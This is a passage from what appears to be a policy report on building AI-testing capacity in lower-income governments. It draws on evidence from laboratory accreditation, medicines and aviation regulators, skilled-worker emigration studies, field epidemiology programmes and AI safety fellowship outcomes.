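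The evaluators suggested that a donor could judge the scheme as a portfolio, in which a few very successful fellows justify the cost of the rest. This is a fair argument for policy advice, because one good decision about power stations may be worth more than the scheme's entire budget. It is weaker for building institutions, because if a donor tries to help ten countries test AI and only one develops an excellent unit, the other nine still can't test the systems their clinics use, unless that unit has the staff and language skills to do it for them.

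### Finding people to lend

Few governments have experienced AI testers to lend, and the Commission's rules would narrow the choice further. A resident adviser with a university degree needs at least three years of specific work experience. The first institutes date from 2023, so at the end of 2026 hardly anyone outside them could have done this work for a government for that long. The people with that experience are also the ones their institutes can least spare. Even for well-established subjects such as tax and agriculture, with 24 national administrations taking part, EU governments have had trouble sparing officials.

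The original case for Twinning is also weaker for AI evaluation. The 2004 consultants valued it because only public officials knew how to apply EU law. Much of the technical skill in AI evaluation is in companies, universities and non-profit testing groups, and a ministry could hire a contractor from one of them to install software or explain how automatic markers go wrong. A government institute can teach other things, such as how to negotiate access with a developer, protect classified information, or tell a minister that a popular product failed its test. Officials could cover these subjects in short visits, while a contractor or a regional university supplied the longer-term technical help.

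An agreement between two institutes counts as twinning, in the EU's sense, when it has a named adviser working in the host's office, a budget, results that the host has to achieve, and a date for a follow-up check. An agreement alone, such as the deeper partnership that the UK and Australia announced in May 2026, is not enough.

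## Laboratories and regulators judged by outside audits

Most of the evidence so far comes from trainees, managers and advisers describing their own work. Medical laboratories, medicines regulators and aviation authorities face a stricter check, because inspectors visit them and score them against a published standard. This makes them the closest parallel to AI testing. Inspectors score the whole institution, so sending staff on a good course is not enough to raise the score.

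In an audit, inspectors score an organisation's procedures, staff, equipment and records against a checklist. Accreditation is a formal decision by an authorised body that a laboratory meets an international standard, usually ISO 15189 for medical laboratories. In proficiency testing, an outside body sends many laboratories the same samples, for which it already knows the correct results, and compares their answers. A good audit score means that a laboratory works in a way that should produce correct results, while proficiency testing shows whether it does, at least for the samples tested. Most of the evidence on training comes from audits.

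### Workshops, projects and stars

Strengthening Laboratory Management Toward Accreditation (SLMTA) started in Kigali, Rwanda, in 2009. Laboratory managers and staff attend three workshops over 12 to 18 months. After each workshop, they carry out improvement projects in their own laboratory, such as keeping test kits in stock, with help from a visiting mentor or supervisor. The course teaches them to work with the resources they already have.

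Auditors score each laboratory before and after the programme on SLIPTA, a checklist from the African office of the World Health Organization (WHO). Its 12 sections include equipment, purchasing and the handling of mistakes. A laboratory needs 55% for one star, 65% for two, 75% for three, 85% for four and 95% for five.

Bungoma District Hospital's laboratory in Kenya scored 38% in February 2011, which earned no stars. On the 275-point checklist that Kenya used later, that score would be about 47 points short of the first star. By its final audit the laboratory scored 92%, which earned four stars and was just short of five. Kenya's accreditation service accredited it in September 2014, 43 months after its first workshop. If Bungoma finished the programme in the average 16 months, it then took more than two years to go from four stars to accreditation.

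*Evidence from 617 laboratories in 47 countries for SLMTA-driven improvement* (Yao and Luman, 2014) covers the programme's first four years, when it trained 1,923 people, or about three per laboratory. By the end of 2013, 302 laboratories had finished. Their average score rose from 39% to 64%, and the share with no stars fell from 85% to 30%.

The same course had very different results in Kenya and Malawi. The median score of the 12 Kenyan laboratories that joined in 2010 rose from 32% to 75%, and all earned at least one star. Among 27 laboratories that joined in Malawi in 2011, the median rose only from 38% to 48%, and 19 still had no stars.

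Far fewer laboratories gained accreditation than improved their scores. Only six had been accredited by September 2014. *Quality and resilience of clinical laboratories in Rwanda* (Rusanganwa, Nzabahimana and Evander, 2024) gives a later total of 397 out of 1,643 laboratories in 56 countries, or about 24%. Some of the others may have joined too recently to have had enough time to gain accreditation.

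The number of accredited laboratories in Africa also grew. *The SLMTA programme*, an account of the scheme, cites a 2013 survey that found 380 accredited laboratories in sub-Saharan Africa, with 91% in South Africa and about 34 in all the other countries combined. *Preparing national tiered laboratory systems and networks to advance diagnostics in Africa* reports about 520 across the whole continent by around 2020. More than 370 of these were in South Africa, which leaves up to 150 elsewhere. The later count includes North Africa, and other programmes were also helping laboratories, so not all of the increase was due to SLMTA.

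### After the mentors left

Yao and Luman had later audits for 92 of the laboratories that had finished, typically 11 months afterwards, and 62% of these laboratories had improved again. This figure may overstate improvement among all the laboratories that finished, because those that arrange another audit may be the ones still working on their problems.

The regional hospital laboratory in Bamenda, Cameroon, did less well at first. Its score dropped sharply 15 months after the last workshop, which *From grass to grace* attributes to staff treating a better score as the end of the job. They had raised their score for documents from 6% to 72% by writing many new policies and procedures, but were then overwhelmed by the work of reviewing them. The documents score fell to 56% and stayed there, even after the staff had recovered in several other areas. Evaluators of the IMF's centre in Central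 Asia recommended written procedures as a protection against staff turnover, but such procedures offer little protection if staff have no time to update them.

The best long-term evidence comes from Rwanda. Rusanganwa and colleagues followed 47 laboratories, some for about ten years. They compared five large referral laboratories, five district laboratories near the borders, and 37 other district laboratories. The border laboratories got far more support, as part of an effort to control epidemics in the region.

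| | Referral (5) | Border district (5) | Other district (37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentoring | 2010–2012 | 2011–2016 | First year only |
| Yearly audits after the programme | No | Yes | No |
| Payments for good performance | No | 2011–2015 | No |
| Average score before | 43.0% | 29.4% | 35.0% |
| At the end of the programme | 69.6% | 70.6% | 64.7% |
| Highest later average | 85.8% (2012) | 87.2% (2015) | Not audited until 2019 |
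| 2017 | 64.6% | 71.8% | Not audited |
| 2019 | 69.2% (four laboratories) | 86.6% | 57.3% |

The other district laboratories lost about a quarter of what they had gained, and 26 of the 37 scored lower in 2019 than at the end of their programme. The referral laboratories had more staff and money than the rest, but their scores fell too once the mentoring stopped. Two of them recovered enough to win accreditation, in 2020 and 2021.

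Rusanganwa and colleagues credit the border laboratories' success mainly to mentoring and regular audits. They doubt that the payments explain it, because scores were still high years after the payments ended. But the laboratories' average score fell to 78.4% in 2016, the year after the last payments, and to 71.8% in 2017, the year after the last mentoring. It then rose again while only the audits continued. The fall suggests that money or mentoring mattered, and the recovery suggests that audits did, but five laboratories are too few for either pattern to be strong evidence.

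The 2019 figure may also be a misprint. The paper gives an average of 86.6% with a 95% confidence interval from 74.1% to 87.0%, whose midpoint is 80.6%. Both 86.6% and 80.6% are well above the score at the end of the programme.

### What stalled laboratories lacked

Many trained laboratories in Kenya were not getting accredited. After seven years, fewer than 10% of those enrolled had been accredited. *Enhancing accreditation outcomes for medical laboratories* (Makokha, Ondondo and colleagues, 2022) reports on 39 laboratories that a task force selected after they had gone between two and seven years without accreditation.

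The task force first met county health directors, hospital superintendents, and purchasing and personnel officers, and asked them to commit resources. Auditors then inspected each laboratory, and mentors spent about 100 days working through the faults the auditors found. American-funded partners made one-off payments for repairs and equipment that the hospitals and counties could not afford. The share of laboratories with at least two stars rose from 38% to 85%, and 34 of the 39 earned accreditation within two years.

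All 39 had already completed the standard course, so a lack of basic training probably wasn't holding them back. In 2017 they received more training along with the mentoring, money and pressure from above, and the study had no comparison group, so it can't show which of these raised scores. Scores rose most for equipment, followed by facilities and safety, where improvements often cost money. *Working toward a sustainable laboratory quality improvement programme through country ownership* reports that these areas were among those that improved least in Mozambique's first SLMTA group, while customer service and purchasing improved a lot. This difference suggests that funding mattered, since staff can reorganise a stockroom after a workshop but need a budget to buy a safety cabinet.

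### Whether a higher score means better testing

Laboratories might have improved anyway as their countries spent more on health. The Rwandan figures allow a rough check, because laboratories there joined the programme at different times. The border laboratories, which joined in 2011, averaged between about 72% and 87% from 2013 to 2017. The other district laboratories had their first audits during those years, and none scored above 47%. If general progress in Rwanda explained the border laboratories' scores, the late joiners should have started much higher. The comparison strongly suggests that the programme and its extra support had some effect, though it isn't a randomised trial.

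Laboratories that started below 25% gained 37 points on average, while those that started at 65% or more gained nine. Chance also explains some of this difference, since some low scorers probably had an unusually bad first audit, and the high scorers had less room to improve. But chance can't account for the 25-point rise in the average of all 302 laboratories, unless the programme chose them because of an unusually bad audit.

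Learning the checklist is a more serious problem. Kenyan managers had sessions on the checklist and on using it to inspect their own laboratories. Rwanda's border laboratories, whose scores held up best, also had by far the most practice with audits. Some of this learning is useful, since a laboratory that records equipment repairs because an auditor will ask for the records may also have fewer breakdowns. But staff may also just learn which documents to show the auditor, which would be the copying of form without function that Andrews and colleagues described.

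The audits were also not always fully independent. Programme leads in each country supplied the scores that Yao and Luman analysed. Both researchers worked for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which helped launch SLMTA, according to *Review of the Stepwise Laboratory Quality Improvement Process Towards Accreditation (SLIPTA)*. In Rwanda, experts in the programme did most of the scoring, and the researchers got most of the data from the National Reference Laboratory, one of the laboratories studied. Accreditation is better evidence because a separate body decides whether to grant it. It isn't a completely separate test, though, since SLIPTA was designed to prepare laboratories for it.

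Proficiency testing would give better evidence of whether the programme made test results more accurate. A laboratory can have a perfect written procedure for HIV tests and still report the wrong result. Yao and Luman estimated that laboratories with at least one star carried out 16% of the tests in their sample before the programme and 68% afterwards. More patients therefore had their tests done in better-rated laboratories, but not necessarily more of them got the right result. A donor could check by sending the same coded samples to laboratories that had finished the course and to others still waiting for a place, then repeating this a few years later.

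### Medicines regulators and WHO's four levels

WHO rates whole national regulators in a similar way. Its Global Benchmarking Tool covers nine functions, including approving medicines, inspecting factories, testing samples and watching for side effects. Assessors check the regulator against more than 268 indicators, according to *Substandard and Falsified Medicines, Regulatory Capacity and Public Health*, and place it at one of four maturity levels.

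| Level | What the regulator is like |
|---|---|
| 1 | Has some parts of a regulatory system, but no formal approach |
| 2 | Reacts to problems and carries out its essential functions only partly |
| 3 | Has a stable, formal system and performs most core functions well |
| 4 | Has an advanced system and keeps improving it |

In August 2026 Mozambique became the tenth African country to reach level 3, after Egypt, Ethiopia, Ghana, Nigeria, Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Tanzania and Zimbabwe, according to allAfrica's *Mozambique Achieves Who Ml3 for 'Having Well-Functioning Regulatory System'* (2026). Most of the ten are low- or lower-middle-income countries. Tanzania was the first, in 2018, and Ghana followed in 2020, according to *Best practices in the African Medicines Regulatory Harmonization initiative*. Mozambique's rating covers medicines and imported vaccines, while a country that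 makes vaccines must also show that it can regulate their production.

Ghana took six years to move from level 1 to level 3, and Zimbabwe went from a level 1 assessment in 2021 to level 3 in 2024, according to the consultancy Sathguru's *Africa's Regulatory Transformation*. Even Zimbabwe took about twice as long as a typical SLMTA course, and a regulator has much more to organise than a single laboratory.

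A regulator usually assesses itself with WHO's tool, writes an institutional development plan to close the gaps, and gets advice and training while it carries out the plan. Regional groups also help. *Best practices* reports that, according to one participant from southern Africa, countries in the region had benchmarked themselves, written plans and were following up on them. In this approach, training is one possible remedy for a known weakness, which avoids some of the irrelevant courses that the World Bank's evaluators found.

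Governments also have a commercial reason to want level 3. Burkina Faso hopes that reaching it would help attract medicine and vaccine factories, according to *Faso Food and Drug Administration (Faso FDA)*. Countries hoping to join the EU were in a somewhat similar position, because they had a reason to keep what their Twinning projects had built. A regulator with such political support may do well with any training programme, and might have improved without one.

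There is some evidence that level 3 can last. South Africa's regulator, SAHPRA, first reached it for vaccines in 2022, and SAHPRA (2026) announced that WHO had reassessed the agency and confirmed the rating in August 2026. This evidence covers one country over four years, and South Africa is richer than most of the others on the list.

The regulators at level 3 are also not a random sample. Only 18 African countries had been through WHO's formal benchmarking by 2024, and a country can assess itself first and fix the faults it finds. In October 2025 about 84% of the continent's regulators were still below level 3, according to *Substandard and falsified medicines in Africa*. The successes show that lower-income countries can build capable regulators, but estimating how often support works would require following all the regulators that received it, including those that never asked WHO for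 a rating.

WHO also evaluates the regulators it helps. A 2014 resolution by its member states, cited in a WHO draft policy, calls on it to evaluate regulators, help them write development plans and give them technical support. An organisation with both roles might be tempted to judge its own help successful. An advisory group reviews the assessments, which gives some protection against this.

### Trained inspectors without an aviation authority

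The link between an assistance project and an outside score is more direct in aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, audits how well governments oversee air safety. Its "effective implementation" score is the percentage of applicable audit questions that a country answers satisfactorily.

From 2006 to 2014 the World Bank spent about $34 million on air safety and security in Burkina Faso, Cameroon, Guinea and Mali. Its *Implementation Completion and Results Report* (2014) gives two ICAO scores for each country:

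| Country | Earlier score | Later score | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burkina Faso | 54.0% (2007) | 61.6% (2014) | 7.6 |
| Cameroon | 44.1% (2006) | 52.1% (2013) | 8.0 |
| Guinea | 7.6% (2013) | 18.0% (2014) | 10.4 |
| Mali | 25.1% (2008) | 46.3% (2011) | 21.2 |

All four improved, and the World Bank presents the scores as representative of what the project achieved for safety. But training was only part of the project, which also paid for X-ray machines, security cameras and fences. One contract for a fence and patrol road at Douala airport took more than 40% of Cameroon's grant. The World Bank acknowledges that Mauritania and Cabo Verde improved without the project. African countries were also improving generally. By the end of 2013, 11 of 54 had reached 60%, according to the Flight Safety Foundation's *Partners and Programs*. By May 2019, 32 of the 52 that had been audited had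 reached it, according to ICAO slides in Sambuz's *Presentation Outline Background and Objectives of the AFI Plan* (2019).

Guinea is the most useful of the four cases. The share of its technical staff who met ICAO's standards rose from 38% to 75%, well above the project's target. The project, using an older audit method, measured the country's compliance with safety standards at 70%. Yet ICAO's full audit put compliance at less than 8% in May 2013, nearly seven years after the project began, and at 18% the following year. Guinea had passed a law to create an independent aviation authority but never set one up. The work stayed with a directorate in the transport ministry that lacked money and still had too few experts, especially in safety.

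In Burkina Faso, by contrast, the share of technical staff who met the standards fell from 40% to 38%, while the country's ICAO score rose and the government created an independent authority. Two countries are too few to establish a general rule, but a donor that counted only qualified staff would have judged Guinea the more successful of the two.

Audit scores can also change quickly. At its 2022 assembly, ICAO praised Nigeria's safety record as among the best in the world, according to Tribune Online's *ICAO appreciates Nigeria for exceptional implementation of safety standards*. The next year Nigeria scored 70%, which Aviation Metric's *Nigeria's NCAA fails ICAO audit, gets 70%* reported as the country's first failure. By April 2026 the score had risen to 91.45%, according to Logistafrica's *Major Leap in Aviation Safety with 91.45% ICAO Audit Score*.

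Nigeria's oversight may really have got worse and then better. But the 2026 score came from a validation mission, which ICAO uses to check whether a country has corrected faults found earlier, so such a mission is more likely to raise a score than lower it. At least some of the later scores for the World Bank's four countries came from missions of the same kind, so those scores may make progress look a little better than a full new audit would.

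*Outcomes of the 2022 OIO evaluation of the AFI Plan programme* reports that ICAO's safety programme for Africa concentrated on assessing countries against the audit questions and gave them too little practical help with the work itself. Some serious safety concerns came back after countries had resolved them. Monitoring was so weak that ICAO's internal evaluators found it difficult to judge whether the programme was effective. ICAO (2025) reported in December that it had since set up a new monitoring system, which could give better evidence on the assistance it plans to provide up to 2030.

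## Whether trained people leave, stay or return

An audit score measures how well a laboratory works but doesn't show where its former staff have gone. If a health ministry's only trained AI tester resigns, the ministry loses her skills wherever she goes, but how much the country loses depends on what she does next.

Emigration does the most harm to national capacity, because public bodies at home can no longer easily use the skills of people who have left. Emigrants may still return or help from abroad.

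A move to a private employer at home does less harm than a move abroad. The ministry can still hire a local firm to write Swahili test questions, for instance, though it shouldn't hire the firm that sells the chatbot. Moves to charities and international agencies also do less harm, since they keep skilled people in the country, though outside its government.

When a trained evaluator transfers to another part of government, the move often harms only the ministry or donor that arranged the training. The country may even gain if she joins a purchasing office and starts asking sellers for evidence. But if she ends up processing tax returns, the country gets no more use from her testing skills than if she had emigrated. Where only one unit tests AI, a few transfers can stop the testing.

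### How the chance to leave can raise skills at home

Batista, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Brain drain or brain gain?*, a review in *Science*, report that one third of the doctors trained in Ghana have emigrated. But they argue that counting departures is not enough to judge the effect of emigration, because the chance of a job abroad also changes what people at home choose to study. If foreign jobs pay far more, more people train for them. Many never get a visa, and those who stay add to the supply of skilled workers at home.

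A country gains from emigration when the chance to work abroad leads more additional people to train than leave. Suppose 40 people a year learn AI testing when none of them can work abroad. If foreign employers start hiring and 60 people train instead, the country has 20 extra trainees. If a fifth of the 60 then leave, it loses 12 people and keeps 48, eight more than before. If only 45 people train and a fifth leave, it keeps 36, four fewer than before.

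If N₀ people would train without the chance to leave, N₁ would train with it, and a share p of those N₁ would then leave, the country ends up with more trained people when N₁ × (1 − p) > N₀. If a fifth leave, the number of trainees has to rise by more than a quarter. If half leave, it has to more than double, and if nine in ten leave, it has to rise more than tenfold.

That many more people can train only if local colleges have room for them and students can pay. If a country has a fixed number of training places and fills them all anyway, N₁ can't exceed N₀, and every departure leaves the country with fewer trained people.

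### Filipino nurses and American visas

The best evidence that this can happen comes from sudden changes in the number of US visas for foreign nurses. The United States made many more available in 2000, and the extra visas ran out in 2007. *Medical Worker Migration and Origin-Country Human Capital* (Abarcar and Theoharides, 2021) compared Philippine provinces that had traditionally sent many nurses abroad with provinces that had sent few, before and after both changes.

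Nurses in the United States earned about 13 times as much as college-educated workers in the Philippines. Enrolment in Philippine nursing courses rose from 90,000 in 2000 to more than 400,000 in 2006, then fell once US visas for nurses ran out. The fall strengthens the evidence that the prospect of emigrating drove the boom, because any other explanation would also have to account for why the boom ended when it did.

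In an average province with strong links to the United States, the new visas led about 32 more nurses a year to emigrate and about 294 more people to pass the national licensing exam. That is roughly nine more licensed nurses for each additional one who left, so the country easily met the condition.

About 38% of the extra candidates who took the exam because of the visas passed it, compared with 58% of candidates before the change. Abarcar and Theoharides couldn't tell whether the pass rate was lower because the new courses were worse or because the students were less able. Most of the extra nursing students seem to have switched from other subjects, since total college enrolment barely changed. But more students finished their degrees, so the number of college graduates rose.

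Most of the new places came from existing private colleges that added a nursing course, and enrolment hardly rose in provinces where few colleges could do that. The response also took time, because a new student needed four years to graduate, while nurses could leave as soon as they had visas. Similarly, a ministry that loses its two AI testers this year gets little immediate help from students who start a degree next year.

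Batista and colleagues illustrate the case with national totals from 2000 to 2006, when 26,835 nurses left for the United States and 113,775 gained a licence. That is about four new nurses for each departure, rather than nine. The totals include people who would have become nurses or emigrated without the visas, so the provincial comparison is a better test of the visas' effect.

A larger supply of nurses did not necessarily create more nursing posts. Abarcar and Theoharides estimate that employment of nurses in the Philippines rose by 83%, but found no large expansion of the health system to explain the increase. The government set up six-month placements in rural health units, partly to help unemployed nurses. A country could similarly train many people to test AI while its ministries had no posts for them.

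### Indian programmers and the technology boom

The second case concerns computer scientists, so it is closer to AI testing. In the 1990s, American technology companies hired many Indian programmers on the H-1B visa, a temporary permit for specialised jobs whose numbers are capped each year. By about 2000, the US industry employed one Indian-born worker for every two people working in India's IT sector.

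Khanna and Morales (2024), in *The IT Boom and Other Unintended Consequences of Chasing the American Dream*, used changes in the US visa cap and in American demand for migrants to study how the chance of emigrating affected Indians' choices. When that chance rose, more students chose computing degrees and more workers chose computing jobs, especially where earlier graduates or workers had gone to America. Many never got a visa, and some who did later returned with new skills. Both groups helped India's computing industry grow.

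Khanna and Morales then modelled both economies to estimate what would have happened if half as many Indians had received the visas between 1995 and 2010. They found that India's IT output in 2010 was 25% higher than it would have been with half the visas. When they assumed that people could not change occupation in response to the visas, India lost from emigration in the model. The gain therefore depends on the visas changing what people choose to study and what work they do, which is the mechanism in dispute.

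The 25% figure is less certain than the count of nurses because no one can observe what would have happened in India with fewer visas. However, one check supports the model. In the data, having 1% more migrants from a region and occupation was associated with 0.56% more local employment in that occupation. The model predicted 0.59% without using that result.

Both countries are large, have many private colleges and faced strong foreign demand for one particular skill. Batista and colleagues acknowledge that outcomes may be worse in poorer or more fragile countries, where people have fewer chances to train or invest. The review also relies heavily on these two studies and shares an author with each, so it is not a fully independent check on their findings.

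Other evidence in the review is mixed. When workers in new EU member states gained the right to work elsewhere in Europe, firms at home became about 6% less productive as graduates left, though the effect faded as the firms adjusted. In 53 African countries, higher emigration of doctors and nurses did not substantially reduce the number at home. Batista and colleagues conclude that governments should try to increase the benefits of migration instead of restricting it, but say there is still little research on which policies do this.

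### Why a training place abroad is not a visa

Donors can't infer from these studies that it doesn't matter if their trainees emigrate, because a sponsored place abroad works differently from an open visa. Anyone who trains can hope for a visa, so thousands of people may prepare at their own expense. A donor usually pays for a fixed number of people, whose managers may have nominated them.

Suppose a donor sends ten officials abroad to learn AI testing and four never return. The brain-gain argument applies only if more than four other people learned AI testing at home because they hoped for a place. That is unlikely if managers choose who goes. It is also unlikely if a country gets only about ten places a year, as it might from China's offer, because few students would choose a degree for such a small chance of a place.

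A donor could make the programme work more like a visa by selecting people through an open exam. If 60 people studied statistics and programming to compete for the ten places, 50 would stay in the country with at least some of the skills. The candidates would need local courses to prepare them, and those who stayed would need local employers who could use what they had learned.

A course abroad can still help without this effect, because it may teach something that nobody at home can. If none of the ten officials could test AI beforehand and six come back able to do it, the country has gained six testers but lost four officials and the work they did. Whether the country benefits overall depends on how useful the six are after they return.

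People who return from training abroad may help others besides their employer. A study cited by Batista and colleagues found that when an African scientist trained in the United States returned home, colleagues who had never left published 12% more. The benefit of training abroad to the home country therefore depends mainly on people coming back, and some sponsors require them to return.

### What happens when people have to go home

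The US government's Fulbright programme pays for foreign students to study in the United States. These students must then spend two years in their home country before they can return to work in America, though they can delay leaving for up to five years to gain experience.

*The Effects of the Foreign Fulbright Program on Knowledge Creation* (Kahn and MacGarvie, 2012) follows 244 Fulbright fellows with doctorates in science or engineering, who were obliged to return home after their studies. It matches each fellow with a foreign student who had no such obligation and who graduated from the same university department at about the same time. Where possible, the two also had the same supervisor and came from the same part of the world.

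The fellows spent 64% of the years after their doctorates in their home countries, compared with 28% for the other students. Despite the rule, about 12% of fellows appeared never to have left the United States, and the researchers found no sign that 23% had spent any time at home.

The fellowship's effect on whether people returned home and the harm to their research were both largest for people from poor countries. The table compares fellows with similar students at four levels of national income per person.

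| Home country's income | Years at home | Papers published | Papers as last author |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher than 25% of countries | +275% | −50% | −82% |
| Higher than 50% | +151% | −34% | −59% |
| Higher than 75% | +79% | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Higher than 90% | +49% | No clear difference | No clear difference |

The last author of a scientific paper is usually the head of the laboratory, so the last column suggests that fellows from poor countries were much less likely to go on to run a productive research group. Kahn and MacGarvie say weaker funding and facilities at home are a likely reason.

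The fellows still contributed more to research at home. They published about 76% more papers with an author based in their own country, and about 48% fewer with an author based in the United States. *Do Return Requirements Increase International Knowledge Diffusion?* (Kahn and MacGarvie, 2013), a follow-up with 249 pairs, found that scientists in the home country cited a fellow's paper 113% more often than a paper by one of the other students. For fellows from poorer countries the difference was 222%. Batista and colleagues report a lower average of 90%, from the journal version published three years later. Scientists who returned to poor countries wrote less, but local researchers cited each paper more often.

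These comparisons probably overstate the rule's effect. Students who already planned to go home lose little by accepting a Fulbright, while those who want an American career have a good reason to refuse one. Some of the most promising students may therefore have avoided the fellowship, which would also make the fellows look less productive. The two groups also differed by country of origin, with 93 Mexicans among the fellows and nine among the other students. Kahn and MacGarvie tried to adjust for ability by comparing people with similar publication records at graduation, and found much the same pattern by national income. A reviewer for the World Bank's development blog still found their paper the least convincing of those discussed there.

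The rule also does not ensure that fellows work for the institutions a donor wants to build. Time spent working for an international organisation such as the UN or the World Bank counts as time at home, and a fellow who does return can work for any employer. A donor that wants to strengthen a particular ministry would have to require fellows to work there, and the ministry would need to have a job ready.

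### Epidemiologists who trained at work

Field epidemiology training programmes, by contrast, teach health officials to track diseases and investigate outbreaks, mostly on the job in their own country's health system. *Field Epidemiology Training Programs (FETP) in the Eastern Mediterranean Region and Bangladesh* (Khader, Al Nsour and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of graduates worldwide at more than 22,000.

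Zimbabwe's programme began in 1993 and Uganda's in 1994. Applicants needed at least two years' work experience. Trainees spent about a quarter of the two-year course in class and the rest in a health ministry department or a local health office, where supervisors watched them work. In each country, the ministry ran the programme with a local university and helped plan graduates' careers.

Mukanga, Namusisi and colleagues (2010), in *Field Epidemiology Training Programmes in Africa*, traced the 261 people who had enrolled in the two programmes by 2004 and graduated. They report that 85% were working in their home country, which is much better than the record of African medical schools. But the figure looks different when it is split by employer:

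| Where the graduates were | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Health ministry | 105 | 40% |
| Local government or another ministry | 21 | 8% |
| University at home | 25 | 10% |
| Charity or international agency at home | 64 | 25% |
| Private sector at home | 8 | 3% |
| Abroad | 25 | 10% |
| Dead or not traced | 13 | 5% |

Charities and international agencies had hired more than twice as many graduates as had emigrated, so the health ministries' main competitors for staff were in their own capitals. The graduates these organisations hired stayed in the country, and many probably still worked on public health, but fewer than half of all graduates worked for any part of government outside the universities.

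The average also hides a large difference between the two countries. Of the 26 people in Zimbabwe's first five intakes, 11 were still in the country, 11 were abroad and four had died. In Uganda, 42 of the first 49 were still in the country. The programmes were similar, so Zimbabwe's economic crisis is a more likely explanation than the training. More than half of the Zimbabweans still in the country came from the last three intakes and had had the least time to leave.

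Results vary as much elsewhere. In South Africa, 24 of the first 30 graduates had joined the public health sector by 2011, according to *Public health systems strengthening in Africa*. In Yemen, according to *Yemen Advanced Field Epidemiology Training Program*, more than 40% of graduates leave the national health system for international organisations, usually for better pay or living conditions.

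*Building Global Epidemiology and Response Capacity with Field Epidemiology Training Programs*, a 2017 overview by people involved in the programmes, estimates that about 80% of recent graduates worldwide still work for their health ministry or an equivalent body. That is twice the share in Uganda and Zimbabwe. The estimate may be higher partly because it covers only recent graduates, and partly because it may use a broader definition of an equivalent body. To give graduates suitable jobs, some countries have created posts such as provincial epidemiologist, while others now require the training for existing posts.

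Mukanga and colleagues credit the high retention to local training, the ministry's involvement, clear career paths and the contacts trainees made at work. They argue that people who train abroad often return to a system they don't know, become frustrated and leave again, but offer only anecdotes as evidence.

About 85% of the epidemiologists were in their home countries, while the Fulbright fellows spent 64% of their time at home and similar students without a return rule spent 28%. These figures are consistent with the claim that people trained at home are more likely to stay, but the groups also differed in other ways. The epidemiologists already had jobs, and often families, in their own countries, whereas the Fulbright fellows were doctoral students who had already been willing to move abroad. The measures differ too, since the epidemiologists were counted at a single date and the students'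 time at home was counted in years. A fairer test would take officials who qualified for either kind of course, assign them by lottery to train at home or abroad, and check where everyone worked five years later.

Until someone runs such a trial, the in-post model looks like the safer choice for AI testing, because it requires the ministry to provide real work and a supervisor from the start. It also avoids giving trainees two years to find a job abroad. A country without a testing unit would need a foreign adviser to supervise the first few groups. Graduates could then supervise later groups, as they do in many epidemiology programmes.

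### What alumni records miss

Most programmes learn what became of their graduates through tracer surveys, which ask former trainees about their current work. Graduates who have emigrated are usually the hardest to reach, so these surveys can overstate retention. Suppose 60 of 100 graduates are still in the country and 40 have emigrated. If 80% of those at home reply but only 30% of those abroad do, the survey will have 48 replies from home and 12 from abroad. The programme will report 80% retention when the true figure is 60%.

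Khader and colleagues could not check for this problem. They received 974 replies from graduates in the Middle East, North Africa and South Asia, but programme directors had passed on the survey link, so nobody knows how many people saw it. Graduates who had left epidemiology altogether had little reason to answer a long questionnaire about it. Among those who replied, more than 80% in each group said they had taken on wider responsibilities, but only 44% were satisfied with their pay and benefits.

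Records can also mislead by leaving people out. *South Africa field epidemiology training program* reports that 59 of 66 graduates, or 89%, were working in South Africa in 2017. Four of the other seven were foreigners who had gone home to public health jobs, as intended. But the 66 exclude anyone who dropped out, didn't finish the master's degree or was unemployed. The programme had enrolled 98 people by 2016, including some who were still training.

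Using place of birth to measure brain drain causes a different error. Studies often count everyone born in a country and living elsewhere, even if they studied abroad. Abarcar and Theoharides cite research showing that almost half of African-born doctors had trained outside the country of their birth. The home countries of those who trained abroad lost people who might have become doctors, but had not paid to train them.

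Even a complete record of where graduates live would not show whether they use their skills. *Field epidemiology training in Tunisia* (Charaa, Letaief and colleagues, 2026) found 0.83 mid-level graduates per 200,000 people, not far below the international target of one, but only 0.57 per 200,000 working at regional or local level. Most of the graduates were in the country, but about a third were not working at the regional or local level, where many outbreaks first appear.

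It is also hard to know how much of a graduate's later work to credit to the course. *Building public health capacity* reports that in Papua New Guinea, more than a third of the graduates who answered a survey had since taken further training, such as a master's degree. Programmes still seldom collect the detail needed to judge the course's contribution. In 2024, *A scoping review on how field epidemiology training programs are addressing regional and global health priorities* found that the share of graduates in particular roles remained unclear, more than 40 years after the first programme began.

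Location will be an even weaker guide for AI testing, because much of the work needs only a computer and an internet connection. A tester in Nairobi may work full time for a company in California, and one who has moved to London may spend her evenings helping Kenya's health ministry check a chatbot. A donor would learn more by tracking everyone who enrolled, including dropouts, and finding out one, three and five years later who employs them and what they last tested. It should count anyone it can't find as missing, and separately ask the ministry who ran its most recent evaluation.

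## Where AI safety fellows and government evaluators go

MATS is one of the largest AI safety fellowships. In summer 2026 it offered each fellow 12 weeks in Berkeley, London or online, with a $15,000 stipend and $12,000 for computing, according to *Apply to MATS Summer 2026*. Its mentors come from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, the UK's AI Security Institute and elsewhere, so fellows get to know likely employers while they train.

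In a 2026 announcement, MATS reported that it had trained more than 500 researchers. Of those who finished before 2025, 80% were working directly in AI safety or security, and 10% had co-founded startups in the field.

The 80% figure is high, but it measures whether people stayed in a field, which is easier than staying in an institution. If a Kenyan official took the fellowship and then joined a company's safety team in San Francisco, MATS could count her among the 80% even though her ministry had lost her. The choice of what to count can halve the result, as with the epidemiologists trained in Uganda and Zimbabwe.

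### What the fellowships' figures show

MATS surveyed its alumni in the third quarter of 2025 and got 123 replies. Its analysis gives no response rate, but the rate was at least 28%, because MATS can't have surveyed more than the 446 fellows it counted when advertising the summer 2026 programme. MATS warns that engaged and successful alumni were more likely to reply, and treats the answers as an upper bound on the programme's impact. The analysis's breakdown by employer conflicts with its text, so it doesn't establish how many alumni work for the leading AI companies.

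Surveyed alumni most often said they had gained better research skills (32 mentions), followed by a stronger CV (30), professional connections (24) and a mentor's reference (21). Fellows keep all of these when they change jobs, and the last three reduce the frictions that Acemoglu and Pischke described, because they help other employers recognise a fellow's skill. A ministry that sent an official on such a fellowship would get back a more capable tester who also had much better job offers elsewhere.

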